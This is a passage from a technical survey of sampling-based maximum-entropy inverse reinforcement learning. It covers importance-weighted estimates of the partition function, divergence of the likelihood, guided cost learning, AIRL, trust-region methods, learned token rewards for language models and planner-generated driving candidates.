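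where U and π are the probabilities that the baseline and sampling policies assign to the actions in τ_j. The transition probabilities appear in both the model and the proposal, so they cancel and nobody has to know them. If the dynamics are random, the method inherits the flaw of the transition-weighted formula, which treats lucky outcomes as choices.

They tested it on a racetrack with 5,100 discrete states, a 50 × 50 grid world, and the game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup. On the racetrack, it learned a nearly optimal policy from ten demonstrations and samples of uniformly random actions, as did maximum-entropy learning with an estimated transition model. In the grid world, each trajectory started at a random position, so the samples gave a poor transition model and the model-based method failed to learn the reward for reaching the goal. The sampling method learned a reward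 similar to the true one from only ten sampled trajectories.

The ball-in-a-cup task had continuous states and actions. Boularias and colleagues used ten motion-captured successes as demonstrations and 290 features, 29 for each of ten time windows. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policies found using the learned reward always caught the ball. Success was easier because one feature indicated whether the ball was in the cup, and the policy search started from slightly perturbed recordings of other human attempts. The test shows that the reward was good enough to guide a local search, a much weaker requirement than estimating Z accurately.

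Uniform actions rarely produce anything like skilled movement in a robot with many joints. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, therefore sampled near the demonstrations. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, give the details of this algorithm, path integral IRL. Around each demonstration τᵢ, it draws samples from a Gaussian with covariance σ(KᵀK)⁻¹, where the matrix K computes accelerations from positions. Independent noise at every time step would make all the samples violently jerky, whereas this covariance produces smooth deviations. The algorithm then maximises

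Σᵢ log [ exp(R(τᵢ, θ)) / Σ_s exp(R(τᵢₛ, θ)) ],

where τᵢₛ are the samples around τᵢ, minus a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues used a fixed set of samples to learn how a redundant arm should choose among joint configurations, and to learn a cost for planning grasping and manipulation movements. They report better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. Mainprice and colleagues applied the method to the movements of people reaching for objects beside a partner. Each trajectory consisted of 23 joint angles at 100 time points, or 2,300 numbers. They let the end of the movement vary among the samples and discarded samples that collided. In most cases, the learned costs predicted the movements better than the baselines did.

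Because the formula does not divide by q, the sum approaches a multiple of ∫q(τ) exp(R(τ, θ)) dτ, not Z, as the number of samples grows, so q becomes the base measure. Mainprice and colleagues describe the fixed sampling distribution as a prior on the kind of motion, which reasonably describes the preference for smoothness. Centring the measure on the person's demonstration is harder to defend, because it compares each demonstration only with variations on itself, much as a Laplace approximation at the demonstration does.

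The quadratic example shows the effect on the scale of the reward. Let d = 100 and m = 25, so that the right answer is θ = 4, and give each demonstration an unlimited number of samples from a spherical Gaussian centred on it. Without importance weights, the constructed results are:

| Standard deviation of the samples per control | Learned θ |
|---|---|
| Very small | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 3.24 |
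| Very large | 4.00 |

More samples cannot correct this error. *Guided Cost Learning* also reports an experiment that failed to recover good costs when the weights were left out. But restoring the weights brings back the problem of dimension. At θ = 1, a typical demonstration with 100 controls is a distance of 10 from the best control sequence. A proposal centred on that demonstration, with the same covariance as the model, has ρ = e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³. Widening it to the best spherical Gaussian reduces ρ only to about 3 × 10²⁰. Local samples can still give useful gradients, but they do not estimate the whole integral.

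*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) also starts with samples around a demonstration, but lets the set grow. The algorithm fits θ to the current set, finds the best trajectory under that θ, adds it to the set and repeats until the cost gap between the demonstration and the best other trajectory in the set stabilizes. The set also includes the demonstrations, and the method again uses no importance weights.

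Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested this on a simulated point moving across a plane from one corner of a square to the opposite one. The cost was a combination of six random landscapes of Gaussian bumps, plus penalties on control and on missing the target. The penalties were known, so the algorithm had to learn only the six landscape weights, from one optimal demonstration and 50 noisy variations of it. Over the iterations, the true cost of the best trajectory under the learned cost moved closer to that of the demonstration. They call the results preliminary and did not compare the method with others.

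Their movements came from a controller with ten basis functions, which leaves far fewer dimensions than choosing a control freely at every step. With ten free parameters and uniform samples, ρ in the box example would be only about 200. Restricting the movements this way often makes sampling feasible, but it also changes the set of trajectories over which Z is defined.

### When the likelihood grows without bound

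A poor sample can do worse than give an inaccurate θ, because the objective may have no maximum. Let the reward be −θf for a single feature f. The demonstration has f = 0.2, and two samples with equal q have f = 0.5 and f = 0.8. Up to a constant, the estimated log-likelihood is

L̂(θ) = −0.2θ − log[½(exp(−0.5θ) + exp(−0.8θ))] = 0.3θ + log 2 − log(1 + exp(−0.3θ)).

The estimated log-likelihood is 3.6 at θ = 10 and 30.7 at θ = 100, and it keeps growing by about 0.3 per unit of θ. Raising θ lowers the reward of both samples faster than that of the demonstration, and the sum includes no trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration to limit θ. If q were uniform over f between 0 and 1, the exact integral would include all the trajectories near f = 0, and the estimate would be θ = 4.8.

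With several features, the test is whether f̄, the average features of the demonstrations, lies inside the convex hull of the sampled features (the set of all their weighted averages). The gradient of L̂ is f̄ minus one such average, in which every sample has positive weight. If f̄ is outside the hull, no choice of θ makes the gradient zero. There is then a direction v in which f̄ scores higher than every sample,

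vᵀf̄ > max_j vᵀf(τ_j),

and moving θ along v raises L̂ forever. If f̄ is in the interior, L̂ has a finite maximum. If f̄ is on the boundary and the hull has full dimension, L̂ is bounded but never reaches its upper limit. Importance weights make no difference to the condition, because multiplying the terms by positive constants does not move the hull. A small linear program can check it before any learning starts, by looking for non-negative numbers λ_j that sum to one and satisfy Σ_j λ_j f(τ_j) = f̄.

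The condition applies directly when all demonstrations share one sample set. If each demonstration has its own set, f̄ must lie inside the average of the separate hulls. Sign constraints on the weights also help, because the weights can then run away only along permitted directions v.

The condition is hard to satisfy when there are many features. With k features, the convex hull of k or fewer samples has no interior. In the favourable case where the samples scatter symmetrically around f̄, a classical result in geometric probability gives 2k of them a 50% chance of enclosing it. The ball-in-a-cup task has 290 features, so it would need 580 samples for that chance.

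High-dimensional controls can cause the same failure with only one feature. In the quadratic example at θ = 1, demonstrations have an average ‖u‖² of d, while uniform samples from the box average 3d. With 20 controls, fewer than one uniform sample in 10,000 has ‖u‖² below 20. With 100 controls, fewer than one in 10¹⁷ has ‖u‖² below 100, and the smallest value among a million samples is typically about 180. The demonstrations' average ‖u‖² is therefore lower than that of every sample, so the fitted θ diverges to infinity although the true value is 1.

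The usual fix is to add the demonstrations to the sample set. *Guided Cost Learning* found this necessary with small batches, because without it the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice". In the two-sample example, adding the demonstration to the sum gives, up to a constant,

L̂(θ) = −log(1 + exp(−0.3θ) + exp(−0.6θ)).

This value cannot exceed zero, and it approaches zero only as θ goes to infinity, because the demonstration is now a corner of the hull. At θ = 10 the value is −0.05, and an optimiser will stop wherever it meets its tolerance. Several demonstrations from the same start can remove the problem if they scatter. Two demonstrations at 0.1 and 0.3 still average 0.2, but 0.2 is now inside the hull, and the fit gives θ = 4.9.

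Regularisation is the other remedy. Subtracting ½λθ² from the objective with the single demonstration included always gives a finite answer, but the penalty then determines the scale:

| λ | Learned θ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 11.1 |
| 0 | infinite |

A penalty on absolute values, by contrast, must be large enough to work. Without the demonstration in the sum, L̂ grows at a rate of 0.3, so subtracting ε|θ| keeps it from growing without bound only if ε is at least 0.3. Boularias and colleagues' method has such a penalty because it allows each feature to differ from its demonstrated average by up to ε. They set ε from the number of trajectories and the range of the feature, without using the distance between f̄ and the hull.

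Aghasadeghi and Bretl add the best trajectory under the current θ to the samples, which addresses the cause of θ's growth. If θ is growing because no sample scores as well as the demonstration, an optimiser will find a trajectory that does, provided one exists. But when the demonstration is optimal for some weights, as it was in their own test, no better trajectory exists, and scaling those weights up never lowers the likelihood.

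### A comparison on the same tasks

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, compared an early version of path integral IRL, the growing set of Aghasadeghi and Bretl, and a new method called MO-IRL. A solver generated one optimal demonstration per task from known cost weights. The tasks were to move a point around one, four or five obstacles, and to reach around four boxes with a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm task used 37 features. The table shows the true cost, in units of 10,000, of the best trajectory under each learned cost. An asterisk marks a trajectory that did not reach the target.

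| Task | True weights | Fixed local samples | Growing set | MO-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one obstacle | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Point, four obstacles | 0.51 | 6.39* | 6.01* | 0.61 |
| Point, five obstacles | 0.50 | 6.09* | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Arm, same task | 7.6 | 323* | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Arm, obstacles and goal moved | 183 | 380* | 394 | 365 |

The fixed local samples failed on four of the five tasks. For the arm there were only 20 of them, too few to enclose any region in 37 dimensions. They also stayed near the demonstration, while MO-IRL's set included paths straight through the obstacles, from which it learned that avoiding obstacles mattered. The growing set did better, but the weights learned from it became far larger than necessary. On the arm, the obstacle weights were so dominant that the robot did not move until Mehrdad and colleagues restricted every weight to between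 0 and 1. They wrote all three implementations themselves and caution that this affects the running times.

MO-IRL keeps the demonstration in the sum and obtains every other trajectory from a solver. It takes small, penalised steps in θ and accepts a step only if the new best trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. Matching features by repeated planning, while keeping θ from diverging, explains its success better than the separate trajectory weights in the partition function, which Mehrdad and colleagues partly credit. Those weights are the factors exp(R(τ_j, θ) − R(τ_demo, θ)) at the current θ, which the ordinary objective already contains. In the reported tests, the sum held just two full-length trajectories, the demonstration and the latest solution, which are far too few to estimate an integral. The method failed on the task with four obstacles when Mehrdad and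 colleagues removed the acceptance test, the penalty and a further step that adds shortened copies of the trajectories.

Work on human reaching has since adopted this approach. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises local sampling for exploring too little of the trajectory space, and extends MO-IRL to weights that change during a movement. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues fitted seven cost terms to a planar reaching task and found that time-varying weights reduced trajectory reconstruction error by 27% on average. A single set of these weights predicted the movements of different people from different starting postures. Both works judge the cost by the best trajectory it produces, so neither tests the overall scale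 of the weights.

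## Improving the sampler while the reward is learned

A fixed set of samples becomes less useful as learning proceeds, because the trajectories that contribute most to Z change with θ. The sampler can instead be retrained repeatedly on the current reward. This requires an objective that moves the sampler towards the model P and can be optimized without computing Z, which a short identity provides.

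### A policy as the proposal

For any proposal q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model is

KL(q‖P) = E_q[log q(τ) − R(τ, θ) + log Z(θ)].

Writing H(q) = −E_q[log q(τ)] for the entropy of q and rearranging gives

log Z(θ) = E_q[R(τ, θ)] + H(q) + KL(q‖P).

The divergence is never negative, so expected reward plus entropy is at most log Z. The two are equal only when q equals the model P, because only then is the divergence zero. Maximising this sum is a standard reinforcement learning problem that does not involve Z, and its solution is the ideal proposal for importance sampling. With deterministic dynamics, a policy can represent this solution exactly.

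In practice the policy is imperfect, and there are two ways to use it. One is to replace log Z with E_q[R] + H(q). This underestimates log Z by KL(q‖P), which overstates the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gradient uses the policy's average features E_q[f] instead of E_θ[f]. The other is to sample from the policy and correct the samples with importance weights, which removes this error if there are enough samples.

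The quadratic example with θ = 1 and d = 100 shows how close q has to be. Let q draw each control from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, where the model's own standard deviation is 1. The gap KL(q‖P) is (d/2)(s² − 1 − log s²). The squared-weight ratio is

ρ = (s² / √(2s² − 1))^d

if s² is above ½, and infinite otherwise. These are constructed results:

| Standard deviation s | KL(q‖P) | ρ |
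|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.2 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 180 million |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 134 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 100 million |

At s = 1.2, about 13,000 samples reduce the error in Z to 10%. At s = 0.8, the gap is similar, but ρ is more than a million times larger. A slightly too wide sampler is therefore safer than a slightly too narrow one. However, the training objective, KL(q‖P), does not encourage wider samplers, because it penalises a policy heavily for producing trajectories that are unlikely under the model but only mildly for missing some of the likely ones.

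### Guided cost learning, step by step

In 2016, *Guided Cost Learning* introduced an algorithm that learns the reward and the sampler together. The sampler is a linear-Gaussian controller, in which the control at each time step is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. It starts out either random or fitted to the demonstrations. Each iteration has five steps.

1. Run the current controller on the robot or simulator and record a few trajectories (five per iteration in the simulated tests).
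2. Add them to all the samples from earlier iterations.
3. Compute the importance weights. The samples come from k different controllers, so divide exp(R) by the average density (1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τ), not by the density of the one controller that produced the sample.
4. Update the reward by gradient steps on small random batches of demonstrations and samples. Include each batch's demonstrations among its samples too, which keeps the objective from growing without bound.
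5. Update the controller on the new reward, but limit how far it can move from the previous one.

The averaging in step 3 protects against a single bad sampler. With k controllers in the mixture, the average density is at least 1/k times each controller's density, so ρ is at most k times the value for the best controller alone. If half the samples come from the Gaussian with s = 0.7 and half from the one with s = 1.2, ρ is at most 268, although the narrow Gaussian alone would make it infinite.

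Step 4 requires the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so the 2016 algorithm fits a single Gaussian to them. The reward is a neural network with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, minus a penalty on squared torques whose weight is fixed in advance. A network this flexible can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so the objective has two extra penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the slope of the reward over time. The other is meant to make the reward rise steadily along each demonstration, although the published formula penalises only drops of more than one unit per step. Both penalties shift the learned reward away from the maximum-likelihood estimate.

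Step 5 does not require a model of the dynamics. The algorithm fits a separate linear model to the recorded transitions at each time step, then solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem subject to KL(q_new‖q_old) ≤ ε. The limit keeps the new controller in the region where the linear models are accurate, and prevents it from overfitting an early, poor reward. (The appendix prints this step as maximising cost, but it has to be a minimisation.)

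### What the robot experiments showed

The simulated experiments compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, all using the same kind of neural-network reward. The tasks were moving a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than either of the older methods. More samples did not usually help the older methods, because the extra ones came from the same unsuitable distribution.

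The researchers then used a real two-armed robot, the PR2, and guided its arm by hand through 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack without breaking the plate. In the other, it had to locate a cup with a camera and pour almonds into it from another cup. The pouring scores are the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

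| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

For someone who wants the reward itself, the most informative pouring result is the 34% scored by another optimiser given only the finished reward. The policy that scored 84.7% had been trained while the reward was still changing, on the same cup position used for the test. According to *Guided Cost Learning*, the rewards for complex movements tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is a reasonable way to imitate a skill, but it does not solve the IRL problem, which is to recover the reward.

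These results also do not show that the algorithm estimated Z accurately. Each movement lasted 100 time steps with seven torques, or 700 controls in total. Even if the sampler were only 20% too wide for each control, ρ would be about 8 × 10¹⁴, and the dish task used 90 samples. The weighted samples evidently gave a useful direction for improving the reward, which is a much weaker requirement than estimating Z accurately.

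A test with a known trajectory distribution comes closer to checking the learned probabilities. The researchers used four Gaussian distributions to generate 40 demonstrations of a point mass moving to the origin, and measured how far the learned trajectory distribution was from the true one. When the importance weights used the demonstrations' true densities, the KL divergence, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66. When they used densities from a fitted Gaussian, it was 272.71, so estimating the density did little harm. Leaving out either all the weights or the entropy bonus still gave about the right mean path. However, the variance was far too high without the weights, and it was zero without the bonus because a policy that only maximises reward always produces the best trajectory.

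The test supports both the weights and the entropy bonus, since both were needed to get the spread right. But the paper's description of 230.66 as very close to the true distribution is generous. That is 2.3 per time step, and if a proposal's KL divergence from its target were 230.66 over whole trajectories, the exp(KL) rule would require about 10¹⁰⁰ samples.

### Learning log Z with a classifier

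Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator classifies data as real or generated. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that guided cost learning is a GAN with a particular kind of discriminator.

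Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of demonstrations and samples from q. If the demonstrations follow the model, the probability that trajectory τ is a demonstration is

D(τ) = [exp(R(τ, θ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ, θ))/Z + q(τ)].

The log-odds of this probability are

log [D(τ)/(1 − D(τ))] = R(τ, θ) − log q(τ) − log Z.

This is a logistic regression whose constant term is −log Z. One can therefore treat log Z as another parameter, b, and learn it with θ by minimising the usual classification loss. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

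E_demo[D] + E_q[D] = 1,

so the average predicted probability over the pool has to be one half. Finn and colleagues show that the b that satisfies this condition is the logarithm of an importance-sampling estimate of Z. The estimate uses the whole pool, and takes the current model as the density of the demonstrations. At that b, the gradient with respect to θ is the same as in guided cost learning, provided the density in the importance weights is held constant. The policy's training loss also turns out to be −E_q[R] − H(q) plus a constant, as the variational identity requires.

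In the quadratic example at θ = 1, the constant the classifier has to learn is 50 log 2π, about 91.9. With unlimited data it finds this constant for any reasonable q, but with limited data it can do so only if the two groups of trajectories overlap. The best classifier makes about 10% errors if the samples have s = 1.2, but only 0.6% if they have s = 0.7. With s = 0.7 and 40 trajectories of each kind, there is a better than even chance that a single threshold on ‖u‖² separates them perfectly. If one does, the classification loss has no minimum, θ diverges, and the learned constant gives no information about Z. A classifier that makes almost no mistakes is therefore a warning sign here, although it would be a success in ordinary classification.

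Classifying individual time steps instead of whole trajectories makes overlap much easier to achieve. For a single control, the same s = 0.7 sampler leaves an error rate of about 41%. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a classifier of this kind:

D(x, u) = exp(f(x, u)) / [exp(f(x, u)) + π(u|x)],

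where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. There is no explicit Z here, but soft value iteration shows where it has gone. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the best classifier has D = ½ everywhere, so f equals log π. For deterministic dynamics and a fixed horizon, that is

f = r(x′, u) + V_t(x′) − V_{t−1}(x).

The sum of f over a trajectory is R − log Z. AIRL therefore learns a log partition function for every state instead of a single constant, and f includes these values. One version of AIRL separates them from the reward by writing f as g + γh(x′) − h(x), so that h can absorb the values and leave the reward in g. This works only if g is restricted, for example to depend only on the state. Otherwise, potential terms can move between g and h without changing f.

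Fu and colleagues reported that AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods when the dynamics changed between learning and use. Newer tests have been less favourable. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) found that AIRL could not learn an informative enough reward in two-player poker, where feedback is rare and the cards are partly hidden. Their version adds a loss for departing from the expert's actions, and it learned faster and more stably. It can also fit f directly to the true rewards along the demonstrations, but IRL is much less necessary when those rewards are already available.

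### When the policy lags behind the reward

All these methods change the reward before the policy has fully adapted to the previous change. Without importance weights, the gradient is f̄ − E_q[f], which does not depend on θ while the policy stays fixed, so nothing stops θ from moving too far before the policy adapts.

A constructed simulation of the quadratic example shows the effect. With d = 100 and m = 25, the correct value of θ is 4. Suppose the policy is always the exact model for some other value φ, so the gradient is 50/φ − 12.5. Both θ and φ start at 1, and in each round θ moves by 0.1 times the gradient. If φ is then set to the new θ, θ rises to 4.75 and then settles at 4. If φ instead moves only a tenth of the way to the new θ, θ rises to about 9.5 after six rounds, falls to about 2.2 after 28, and approaches 4 in shrinking oscillations. The learned scale of the reward then depends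 heavily on when training stops.

Importance weights correct for the lag in principle, but with 100 controls they work only while θ stays close to the value the policy was trained for.

Separate peaks in the reward can also make training oscillate. In the earlier example of two routes around an obstacle, 90% of drivers pass on the right, and the correct extra reward b for doing so is 2.2. If the policy always passes on the right, the estimate of log Z rises one for one with b. The objective is then 0.9b − b, so training lowers b without limit. Once b is low enough for the policy to switch to the left, the objective becomes 0.9b, and training raises b again. This cycle can continue unless the policy represents both routes at once, which a single linear-Gaussian controller cannot do.

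Finn and colleagues see an advantage in a generator that concentrates on some of the peaks, because it produces realistic behaviour. A limited model fitted by maximum likelihood may instead put much of its probability between the peaks, where no demonstrator goes. This is a good argument for imitation, where the goal is a policy, but missing peaks cause errors in the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues also recommend adding demonstrations to the samples, which covers the routes that people took but not a high-reward route that nobody demonstrated.

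### Recursive and trust-region methods

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning a reward while observations are still arriving, for example to infer the goal of a pursuing radar. The guided cost learning objective prevents this because it contains the logarithm of a sum over all the samples. The method replaces this term with an upper bound that is a plain average, so the loss becomes the mean cost of the demonstrations minus the mean cost of the samples, with no importance weights. It then pairs each new observation with one sample from the current policy and updates the reward with a single Newton step (a gradient step scaled by the estimated curvature).

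The bound is a weak justification for the method because it holds only up to a constant that grows with the range of possible trajectory costs. If total costs can differ by 100 units, the slack can be nearly 99. The variational identity better explains why the method can work. For a fixed policy, the new loss differs only by a constant from the loss obtained by replacing log Z with E_q[R] + H(q), so it is accurate when the policy is close to the model. But Ghanem and colleagues use a planner that draws controls from a Gaussian with a fixed covariance. In the quadratic example, a sampler of fixed width gives the same gradient at every θ, so the scale of the learned reward depends on regularisation and on when training stops.

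They compared the methods by the true reward of the sampled trajectories, averaged over all training episodes and scaled so that the expert scores 1. Every method used the same planner. The recursive method scored 0.68 on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, compared with 0.25 for guided cost learning, and 0.50 against −0.23 on a simulated running robot. On a one-legged hopping robot it scored 0.803, close to the best alternative's 0.799. In the radar task its mean cumulative reward was 924.78, against 423.49 for guided cost learning and 196.53 for AIRL. Averaging over all episodes favours fast learners, which suits the intended use but makes the score a weaker measure of final reward. The Newton step needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so the tests used very small networks.

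*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lag by limiting how far the reward can move before the policy adapts. The goal is to maximise the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which equals the expert's expected reward minus the soft value of the starting state (log Z when the dynamics are deterministic). The method replaces this with a surrogate objective that keeps the old policy fixed while the reward changes. The surrogate matches the log-likelihood in value and slope at the old reward, and by the variational identity it can only overestimate it elsewhere. The paper proves that the error is at most Cε, where ε is the largest change in any one-step reward. If each update maximises the surrogate minus Cε, the true likelihood never falls.

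The guarantee is correct but not useful in practice, because the procedure it covers never learns anything. With discount factor γ, changing every one-step reward by at most ε can raise the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99. The penalty is at least 20,000ε for each available action, so the penalised objective is always largest when the reward does not change.

The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a much smaller coefficient that it adjusts during training. The coefficient goes up if the last update changed the reward by more than a target amount, and down if it changed the reward by much less. PIRO alternates several rounds of policy training with several gradient steps on the reward. The proof no longer applies, so the evidence for PIRO is experimental. The table shows returns under the true reward on simulated robots, averaged over five runs. Each method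 was given one expert trajectory per task, or ten for the pen task. Maximum-likelihood IRL is an earlier method that alternates single policy and reward updates with no limit on the change in reward.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | Maximum-likelihood IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 991 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 281 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 73 |
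| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 14 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 2,251 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −594 |

On the five walking and running tasks, PIRO scored between 1% and 18% higher than maximum-likelihood IRL, and both scored far higher than AIRL. Limiting the change in reward seems to help, but maximum-likelihood IRL achieved most of the improvement over AIRL without it. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PIRO depends on a stable policy optimiser and needs fresh samples from each new policy. The scores are also based on returns, which do not test the scale of the learned reward.

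### Rewards for language-model reasoning

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) applies guided cost learning to language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The learned reward scores every token, so it can guide training before the final answer is known. Text generation suits the maximum-entropy formula because the transitions are deterministic and the model gives the exact probability q(τ) of any answer it produces. The difficulty is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 3,000 tokens.

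Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four expert solutions for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. The model in training writes four answers per problem, and the reward update compares these with the expert solutions using weights exp(R)/π. The model then trains on a combination of the learned reward and a check of whether the final answer is correct, with the check weighted 10 or 20 times as heavily.

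Two changes that make rePIRL's training more stable also move it away from estimating Z. It counts the model's correct answers as expert solutions, so the weighted sum contains only failed answers, and its reward loss uses the average reward per token instead of the total. The weights are also likely to be very uneven. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5, answers of 800 and 1,000 tokens have log-probabilities of −400 and −500. Unless the learned reward offsets this difference, the longer answer's lower probability gives it e¹⁰⁰ times the weight. In practice, rePIRL therefore learns to distinguish good answers from a few heavily weighted failures.

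This still appears useful. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved when each model always chooses its most likely next token. The baseline uses the same policy training algorithm with only the check on final answers.

| Model and subject | Baseline | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, mathematics | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, coding | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 38.4 | 41.6 |
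| 4 billion parameters, coding | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The gains in mathematics shrank to 0.7 and 1.2 points when the researchers instead averaged over 16 randomly sampled answers per problem, a measure less sensitive to chance. The smaller model took 13.3 hours to train on mathematics, compared with 9 hours for the baseline.

Other experiments in the same work give better evidence about the learned reward. When the training reward left out the check on final answers, the smaller model improved by 13.6 points on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The baseline, which had the check, improved by 17.6 points. So the learned reward carried much of the information about correctness. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the importance weights with additional policy updates, but the weighted version did better on every mathematics benchmark. The weights therefore help train the reward even when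 there are too few samples to measure Z.

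## Using a motion planner to generate candidate trajectories

Guided cost learning and its successors have to learn by trial which trajectories are feasible. For driving, existing motion planners can take a car's current state and a map and produce trajectories that the car can physically follow. Several groups have used a finite set of these trajectories as candidates, replacing the integral Z with a short sum.

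### From a planner to a likelihood

The procedure has four steps.

1. For each demonstration τᵢ, start the planner from the same state and generate K trajectories τᵢ₁, …, τᵢ_K.
2. Predict how the surrounding traffic would respond to each one, and compute its features. Rescale the features so that their units do not matter.
3. Decide what represents the demonstration in the calculation, either its own features or those of the closest candidate.
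4. Replace Zᵢ(θ) with a sum over the candidates, and choose θ to maximise the average over all demonstrations of

θᵀf(τᵢ) − log Σ_j exp(θᵀf(τᵢⱼ)),

usually minus a penalty on large weights.

As with any fixed set of samples, the simulations run only once and each update of θ is cheap.

If the demonstration is one of the K candidates, dividing its exponentiated reward by the sum over all K candidates gives its softmax probability. The original model is a density over all control sequences, whereas this one assumes that the driver could choose only among the K candidates. A reward of zero now gives every demonstration a log-likelihood of −log K, so likelihoods are comparable only if they use the same candidate lists. The number of candidates in each region also acts as the base measure, as in the earlier example of 90 lane-keeping candidates and 10 lane changes.

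### One update with three candidates

Suppose a car comes up behind a slower one, and the planner offers the three constructed options below. The two features are delay and closeness to other cars, both scaled between 0 and 1. The recorded driver chose B.

| Candidate | Delay | Closeness | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | 0.9 | 0.2 | 33% | 27% |
| B: change lane into a wide gap | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33% | 40% |
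| C: cut in sharply | 0.0 | 0.9 | 33% | 33% |

Start with θ = (0, 0), which makes the options equally likely. The expected features are then the plain averages, 0.4 for delay and 0.5 for closeness. The gradient is the driver's features minus these averages:

(0.3, 0.4) − (0.4, 0.5) = (−0.1, −0.1)

With a step size of 10, the new weights are θ = (−1, −1). The rewards of A, B and C become −1.1, −0.7 and −0.9, which gives the probabilities in the last column. The expected features are now 0.36 and 0.51, so the next gradient is about (−0.06, −0.11) and the learner puts more weight on avoiding closeness.

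Repeating the update on this scene alone would make the weights grow without bound. B's feature vector is a corner of the triangle formed by the three feature vectors, so it fails the convex-hull condition for a finite solution. Other scenes or a penalty must limit the weights.

### Four ways to generate the list

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses a search-based planner. From each state, the planner samples accelerations and wheel angles as smooth functions of time, simulates the results, and repeats this from the states it reaches. To stop the number of branches from growing exponentially, it discards redundant states with low reward. About 4,000 trajectories remain in each planning cycle.

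This pruning makes the candidate set depend on the reward the planner was using at the time. Rosbach and colleagues compare their approximation to Markov chain Monte Carlo, but a pruned search, unlike Markov chain Monte Carlo, does not draw from a specified distribution. They stored the candidate sets and then fitted 12 reward weights to them, noting that regenerating the sets with the improved reward should speed up convergence.

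SMIRL, a 2020 driving method by Wu and colleagues, generates paths, then speeds. It treats a path as an elastic band whose points pull on their neighbours, while obstacles push the band away and lane centres attract it. A graph search keeps the collision-free paths on which these forces stay below a threshold, and a simulated steering controller smooths them. For each path, SMIRL then finds the fastest speed profile within the car's limits and adds cubic variations around it. Where two cars might meet, it does this separately for yielding and for going first.

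Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidate trajectories from the driver's possible intentions, which they represent as combinations of up to three target lanes and 11 target speeds. The speeds range from 5 metres per second below the current speed to 5 above it. Polynomial curves lasting five seconds connect the current state to each target.

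*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) introduced DriveIRL, which follows a given route. It generates candidate trajectories by combining constant accelerations, from −5 (hard braking) to 1.5 metres per second squared, with several curves that bring the car back to the lane centre. An optional safety filter removes candidates that might lead to a collision, and a neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest.

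| Method | Candidates per scene | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | About 4,000 | Recorded drives on straight and curved roads, without moving traffic |
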